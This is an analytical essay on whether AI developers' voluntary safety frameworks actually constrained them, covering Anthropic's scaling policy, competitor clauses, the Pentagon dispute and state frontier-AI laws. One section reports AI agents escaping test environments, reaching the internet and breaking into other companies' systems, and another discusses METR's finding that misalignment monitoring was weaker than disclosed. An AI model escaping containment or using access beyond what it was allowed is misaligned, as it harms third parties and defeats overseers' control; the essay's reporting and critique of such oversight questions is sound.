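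These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. They also have good reasons to keep quiet about how they protect their model weights, and commercial reasons to protect them well regardless of their commitments to the White House. The low security scores may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure more than poor security. Other scores are too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated audio and images, but many got those points because they made no audio or image models.

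The study also doesn't show whether the commitments were binding. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which companies do anyway to attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. We would expect this pattern if companies mostly did what already suited them, but also if a few took the promises seriously. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they had done about it and whether they would have done it anyway. Without such reports, the best evidence comes from limits that became costly to keep.

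### The safeguards Anthropic activated in 2025

Anthropic's stricter safeguards against weapons misuse are the clearest case of a framework changing what a company did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was well short of being able to help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed that line and meet a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which covers both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer show this, and activated the standard.

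The policy also set out what would happen if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, for security problems, delete the weights. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to go that far.

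Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with complaints that the classifiers had blocked harmless requests, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same classifiers.

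Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the later rewrite of the policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company would not have made its models this resistant to misuse without something very much like the policy. Karnofsky has a stake in that claim, but in the same essay he admits doubts that someone who only wanted to advertise the policy would probably have left out. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on stolen weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work.

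Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it took effect. On May 14, 2025, it amended a footnote on which thieves the security measures had to stop. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded every "sophisticated insider", defined as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor. Karnofsky reports that some people had believed the standard covered employees with such access, and thinks covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

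The limit restricted what Anthropic could do, and Anthropic kept to it, although it first removed a part it might not have been able to meet. Nobody outside the company could have enforced it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic described the burden on its operations as reasonable, which is probably much of the reason it kept the safeguards.

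### Clauses about competitors

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

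METR, which wanted these frameworks to succeed, suggested when it proposed them in 2023 that developers leave themselves some flexibility, because the world might be no safer if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued. Under its proposal, a developer would first try every other remedy, including lobbying intensively for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

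Anthropic's clause became broader. GovAI traced it to the original policy, which allowed the company to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. By the spring of 2025, all three companies had made their limits partly conditional on what others did.

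A condition like this can be easy to meet when a company has several rivals. Suppose it has four, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. The limit would probably become optional, even though any one rival is unlikely to release such a model.

How far a company can lower its safeguards depends on the clause's wording. Two companies that both used OpenAI's clause could not push each other's safeguards down, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But a competitor with no limits could lead a company to drop most of its safeguards, since it would only have to stay slightly stricter than that competitor. Anthropic's 2025 clause did not require the company to stay stricter than its competitors. It did require the company to admit how dangerous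 AI systems had become, including its own, and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of its clause, so there is no sign that the clause has weakened a safeguard. If OpenAI does use it, the company itself will decide whether the conditions hold. The evidence it publishes about the other developer will then be the best indication of its motives, because a company reluctantly responding to a real danger has good reason to publish that evidence, whereas one looking for an excuse will want to keep it vague.

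### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's 2025 policy described its framework as "a public commitment" that the company would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that commitment. The company moved its more demanding safeguards into industry-wide recommendations and added, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

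Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

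GovAI pointed out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors do so or if it is clearly ahead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. In that case, the old policy would have required it to keep its safeguards until it had grounds to lower them, while the new one lets it proceed unless it has strong evidence that would require it to wait.

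Anthropic's main reason was that a company pausing alone might make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's models were also approaching thresholds that required safeguards it thought too demanding for one company. According to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable probability that the models would cross them within two years. Protecting the model weights from state-backed thieves by then would have required pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with much the same effect.

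Karnofsky also thought the old promise had begun to distort Anthropic's judgment of its own models. When finding that a model has crossed a threshold could trigger a pause of several years, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, an ability that was one of its thresholds. It added that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have triggered a pause by itself, but it would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had reduced the risk of misaligned models to an acceptable level. The new policy drops that requirement.

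Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Rewriting the promise openly was more honest, and competitors and legislators also learned from it what one of the most safety-minded companies was unwilling to do alone.

GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The ASL-3 protections stayed, and the company promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that found a better safeguard at comparable cost. The losses were all promises about future action, chiefly to pause and to make the model weights much more secure. GovAI reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic would now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It still worried that a report of unacceptable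 risk would provoke far less reaction than a company actually stopping.

Critics called the change a broken promise. They argued that a policy is not a commitment if the company that made it can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient, and that people had relied on this one, sometimes when deciding where to work. Some recalled Anthropic employees assuring them that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

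Karnofsky replies to the critics that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the policies were meant to lead to regulation, which would do what no company could do alone. METR's 2023 proposal is good evidence for this account, since it already included an exception for competitors and described the policies as a step towards stricter rules. But the account does not fully answer the criticism, because the exception was in a footnote, while the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards was in the first sentence of the policy's summary.

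The pause commitment is not known to have stopped Anthropic from training or releasing anything before the company dropped it, and nobody outside could have enforced it. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, but Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations. The company raised its estimate of what it would lose by keeping the promise (*K*) as the models got closer to thresholds that it saw no way of meeting. It did not claim to have found that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

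Anthropic has since moved slightly back toward its earlier position. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In the July version of its policy, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the policy doesn't cover. A critic can quote that sentence if the company doesn't pause, but Anthropic could truthfully say that it had considered pausing.

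### The Pentagon contract

Three days after publishing the new policy, Anthropic lost its largest government customer because of a limit it refused to drop. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited using Claude to incite violence or develop weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. After reports that the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked about the Pentagon's use of the model. Officials began to worry that the company might object to some missions, and they asked all their AI suppliers to permit use for "all lawful purposes".

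Anthropic was willing to adapt most of its policy for the military, but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that such weapons might one day be critical for national defense, but today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons went further than the Pentagon's directive, which requires senior review of some of these weapons but bans none.

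On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security, told military contractors not to work with it, and allowed up to six months for the switch to other products. Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

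The two courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company in its dealings with everyone else, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A week later a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

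On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly during an important operation. The decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defense work.

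On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had apparently not responded by November 20. That day, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

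Anthropic's two restrictions have held under more pressure than any other limit an AI company has set for itself. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned stock market listing, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company in litigation has a reason to emphasize its losses, but even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's maximum value. Anthropic could have offered to drop the restrictions at any point after February, but it went to court instead.

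The limit was binding because Anthropic gave up a contract it would otherwise have kept. Its effect on safety is much less certain. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so the refusal may not have prevented any particular use. The Pentagon can also turn to another supplier. The restriction will affect the uses Anthropic objects to only if the other suppliers refuse too or Congress makes a rule for everyone.

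Nobody could have forced Anthropic to keep the limit, but Anthropic had some power to enforce it against the Pentagon because it controls how Claude behaves. That control alarmed the court. If the decision stands, the government will have a stronger reason to exclude a supplier that builds restrictions into its model than one that only writes them into a contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Other developers now know roughly what might happen if they refuse, and may decide not to set limits they would have to defend this way.

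### Accidents, assessors and resignations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic had also disclosed incidents in which agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

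OpenAI's pause in training was a binding limit, since the company would otherwise have continued. But it paused in response to an accident, and it alone decided when to resume. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signers acknowledged that competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing down by itself. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. An accident can evidently lead a company to stop for a while and ask for rules, as the theory of shared reputation predicts, but we can't infer from this how long it will hold back alone.

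Outsiders have also begun to check what the companies report about themselves. This matters most at Anthropic, which replaced a promise to pause with regular risk reports. METR examined part of one report in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

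METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without access to those examples, a reader would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring. The review is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but not about later ones, because the protection that comes from limited capability will weaken as Anthropic makes its models more capable.

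Both companies have since let assessors work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

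These rights are stronger than anything in the companies' earlier frameworks, and a critical report could make it harder to drop a safeguard (*D*). But they still depend on the companies' permission, and no assessor at either company can stop a release. Delaying a report may matter as much as redacting it, because a warning published after a model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

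Some employees left in the same months. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Yoshua Bengio then urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

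Threatening to resign may influence a company more than resigning does. A company that fears losing a respected researcher has a reason to keep its safeguards. Once the researcher has gone, the public may pay more attention, but the company has one fewer person arguing for caution internally. If many people followed Bengio's advice, the internal pressure that produced the ASL-3 safeguards would weaken. Neither departure is known to have changed a particular limit.

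### Why some limits survived

| Limit | Was it binding? | Did it hold? | Could anyone else enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Unclear | Companies documented about half | No |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards (2025) | Yes | Yes, after Anthropic narrowed them | No |
| OpenAI's safeguards with a competitor clause (2025) | Partly | No announced use of the clause | No |
| Anthropic's pause commitment (2023 to 2026) | Not yet | No | No |
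| Anthropic's limits on military use (2026) | Yes | Yes, so far | No |
| OpenAI's pause in training (2026) | Yes | For a time | No |

None of these limits had outside enforcement, so enforcement can't explain why some held and others didn't. The most useful comparison is between Anthropic's pause commitment and its limits on military use. Within a single week, the same leaders dropped the pause commitment and defended the military limits. The company's finances and the government in office were the same for both decisions, so the explanation probably lies in the limits themselves.

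The limits' effects on Anthropic's position at the front of the field explain the difference better than the amount of money at stake does. The military limits have cost Anthropic billions by its own account, while the pause commitment had not yet prevented a single release. After losing the Pentagon as a customer, Anthropic could still train its next model and sell it to almost everyone else. A pause would have stopped that work, and the setback would have grown with every month that competitors continued. The ASL-3 safeguards fit this explanation too, since they took staff and money but let Anthropic keep releasing models.

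The limits also differ in how they depend on competitors. Anthropic can keep its own model out of mass surveillance whatever other companies do, though the surveillance may still happen if a rival agrees to help. A pause is meant to lower the total risk to the world, and a rival that keeps going can cancel most of that benefit. A company that sincerely cares about safety could therefore defend the military limits at great expense and still conclude that pausing alone was pointless. A company that cared mainly about staying competitive would make the same two choices, so the comparison is weak evidence about Anthropic's sincerity either way.

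Giving up the military limits would also have had a much clearer meaning than dropping the pause commitment. Anthropic would have had to agree to two uses it had publicly refused, on a known date and under pressure from a named official, and its employees and customers would have understood this at once. The pause commitment depended on thresholds that Anthropic itself found ambiguous, and the company could remove it by revising a long document before it had to decide whether any model required a pause.

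These conclusions rest on a few episodes, most of them from one company that publishes more about its own policies than its competitors do. OpenAI may soon provide another test, because it is revising the framework in which it promised to halt development at its Critical level. That promise has the same weaknesses as the one Anthropic dropped. OpenAI would lose its place at the frontier by keeping it, its benefit depends on what rivals do, and the company's leadership can change the text. If the revised framework still requires a halt, and OpenAI halts while a competitor continues, that would be strong evidence against the pattern seen so far.

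## Developers' lobbying, the new AI laws and the effect on competitors

Nobody outside the AI companies could enforce the limits they set for themselves. When states began to write laws on frontier models, the companies had to decide whether they wanted anyone else to enforce those limits. Their positions changed considerably between 2024 and 2026.

### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have turned much of AI developers' first safety frameworks into law. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, an outside auditor. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a similar promise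 in their frameworks.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that companies might leave California. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators dropped most enforcement before a catastrophe and instead held companies liable afterwards if their precautions had been poor. Legislators accepted much of this, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

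Anthropic's request was in tension with its own policy, which was entirely about acting before harm occurred. The company may have trusted its own judgment more than a new agency's, and the science was still at an early stage. But a firm that wanted others to hold it to its promises would have had less reason to ask for that change.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not require audits or forbid any release. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, but OpenAI did not endorse it. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with a federal testing center. A year later OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed SB 53 among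 the laws the company "has supported", which overstates its support before the bill passed.

The European code helps companies show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The code is only partly self-imposed, because a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act in some other way. Signing was also less of a burden for the three leaders than it would have been for a company starting from nothing, because they already had frameworks.

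### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stronger bill than SB 53. The RAISE Act forbade the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried publicly that it was too broad and might burden smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, replied that it did not apply to those companies.

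Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An audit requirement was also dropped after months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The public record does not show which company asked for which cut, so we can't infer from OpenAI's support for the final law whether it wanted the original one.

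The final version of New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that large developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that a state agency can write further rules. However, the New York law has no protections for whistleblowers.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* found no equivalent in California or New York law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. Three technology trade groups opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. A fourth,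 TechNet, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate by a wide margin. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information, partly to address Anthropic's concerns. Lawmakers also ruled out private lawsuits and delayed the audits until 2028.

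Support for SB 315 is the best evidence that the two companies would accept outside enforcement, because the bill had a real chance of passing and other technology firms were fighting it. It required more of OpenAI than of Anthropic, whose own policy already called for an outside review of its procedures about once a year. OpenAI had promised outside testing only when it thought this warranted and feasible. Neither company had to accept much risk, though, because the auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework and doesn't judge whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, said in Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous.

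In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate independent safety assessors and one to set standards for AI auditors. Lehane said the company had not backed some of them before but reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could influence only the governor's decision.

### Federal pre-emption and campaign money

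Companies also disagreed about whether states should write these rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. This is close to the textbook case of pre-emption. Two months later the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the ban publicly, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

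*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) lists three actions by the Trump administration: a December 2025 order against state AI laws, a March 2026 proposal for a uniform national standard, and a June 2026 order that set up voluntary federal testing. The June order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

OpenAI has since changed its approach. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), it advocates "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's laws until Congress adopts the result. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, so matching laws there could work almost like a national law. But OpenAI still warns against a patchwork of state rules and wants states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

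Anthropic would leave the states more authority. Anthropic (2026) proposes that Congress override state law only if it passes federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic recommends. Even then, the override would cover only the functions that Congress took over, and a company that complied with federal law could still be sued under state law. A developer trying to escape strict regulation would be unlikely to propose these terms.

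Campaign spending is harder to dismiss as public relations. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million in commitments for the 2026 elections. The group wants a single set of national rules and opposes candidates who favor stricter state laws. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into groups of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

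Brockman's donations were personal, and OpenAI can fairly say that they were not company policy. But OpenAI counts the RAISE Act among the laws it supported, while Brockman, its president, was helping to fund a campaign against the man who wrote it. Anthropic's spending matched its public position more closely, but that position might also have burdened its competitors.

### The proposals of summer 2026

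On June 4, 2026, less than four months after dropping its commitment to pause alone, Anthropic called for a way for developers to pause together. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that AI systems might become able to build their own successors, and that the world should have the option of slowing down. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a real pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also need a way to check one another and agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

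Anthropic gives up little by making the offer unless someone solves verification, which the company admits is hard. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever cheats might take the lead. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks verification is nearly hopeless because an inspector cannot tell a data center training an AI model from one forecasting the weather. His argument is stronger for a modest model trained on rented computers than for a frontier training run, which needs an enormous concentration of chips.

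Some critics doubted the motive. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that Anthropic's warning came days after the company confidentially filed to go public. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treated the warning as the old fear of losing control, with more rational arguments. The timing hints at a financial motive, but warning that the industry may have to stop is an unusual way to attract investors.

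Six days later Amodei called for regulators to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework is more tentative about blocking models. It firmly proposes requiring outside evaluation and published reports, with fines that grow with global revenue, but it presents the power to block a model only as a set of options. Under one option, an agency would have to persuade a court. Under another, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. The framework also suggests policymakers could begin with something lighter.

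OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concentrated on international standards. He raised the idea with heads of state at the G7 summit in June, where he was the first executive to speak, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes the *Financial Times* article that followed. Under the proposal, a forum led by the United States would set standards, assess risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Access to the technology gives governments an incentive to join only if they badly want what the leading laboratories sell, so the plan would make those laboratories' products part of the enforcement. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*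 recommended accepting the executives' offer with changes, so that governments and civil society would help write the standards and the standards would be enforceable.

Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body attracted the widest support. It would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis briefed the White House, European officials and rival laboratories for months before publishing the plan, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported praise from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and cited a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body.

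The employees' petition to the US government, an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28. The employees asked for ways to slow automated AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to rough figures in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory had signed by that evening. These shares are a poor measure of what researchers think, because the employee counts come from LinkedIn and include many people who do no AI research.

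The developers were asking governments to act first, but in September the sponsors of the three state laws called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with independent verification. Their reason, given in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), was that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. Six days later Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", and that shared standards should cover when development slows or stops. This was a promise to negotiate, and the laboratories had not reached a joint agreement on pacing by early December.

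### Do the rules protect the leaders?

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen accused AI chief executives of wanting the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software. He compared them to the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", who profit from restrictions that the Baptists support on moral grounds. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt start-ups.

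Open-source developers have a related worry about competition. Some companies publish a model's weights so that anyone can run or modify it. In July 2026 Microsoft organized and published an open letter defending this practice. The letter warned that a few closed models would become single points of failure and weaken competition. Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation signed it, among others, and OpenAI joined later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) compares it with the staff letter of the same week. Anthropic did not sign, and replied that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

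Defenders of the laws answer that small firms are exempt. In New York, a developer faces the main duties only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

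Nobody can yet measure the cost of complying with the New York and Illinois laws, because they take effect in January 2027. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI products from scratch, but frontier models need far more specialized testing. If compliance cost $4 million a year, three hypothetical developers with models above the computing threshold would fare as follows.

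| | Start-up | Firm just above the line | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $510 million | $20 billion |
| Subject to New York's main duties? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | None (20% without the exemption) | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Time needed to earn the maximum first fine | Not applicable | 17 hours | 26 minutes |

Even with the exemption, the start-up must publish a short report on each new model and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk found that the law provides penalties only for large developers.

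Relative to revenue, compliance costs a firm just above the threshold 40 times as much as it costs the leader. Crossing the threshold also carries a small penalty. If a firm grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue and keeps 25 cents of each new dollar as profit, it earns an extra $5 million and spends $4 million of that on compliance. But it pays this penalty only once, and training a model costs far more. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million chip-hours and cost $83 million. The law would add about 5 percent to the cost of one such training run, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone competes at the frontier.

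The way a state funds the administration of its law also affects competitors. New York divides the cost among the large developers. If the state spent $4 million a year and charged four developers equal shares, our middle firm would pay 0.2 percent of its revenue and the leader 0.005 percent. Charging in proportion to revenue would remove that gap.

The legislature's version defined large developers by whether they had spent $100 million on computing power. The final version uses revenue instead, so a laboratory with billions from investors but few customers escapes the main duties, however capable its model is. Anthropic proposes closing this gap by also covering any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This makes sense for safety, since revenue has little to do with danger. It would also cover the well-funded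 newcomers that Anthropic has most reason to fear as competitors, and the proposal doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

The simplest version of the entrenchment charge, that the rules mainly protect incumbents, fits the companies' behavior poorly. If it were right, all the incumbents should want the rules, but Meta and several trade groups that represent large technology companies have fought them. Sacks's account had also changed by July 2026, and he said that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct federal regulation.

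### What a license would change

A reporting requirement takes up a company's staff time, while a licensing requirement can also delay the release of its products. The review that Hassabis proposes could last up to 30 days. If a new model would stay ahead of its rivals for six months, a 30-day wait would use up a sixth of that time. A leader can sell its previous model during the wait, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

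If every developer waits equally long, their relative positions don't change. The larger risk to newcomers is failing the tests and having to wait again. Hassabis proposes that the standards body at first develop its tests in consultation with the frontier laboratories, then build up the capacity to write its own. The established companies would therefore have the advantage of helping to write the tests that their future competitors must pass, even though they may be the only people who can write them well.

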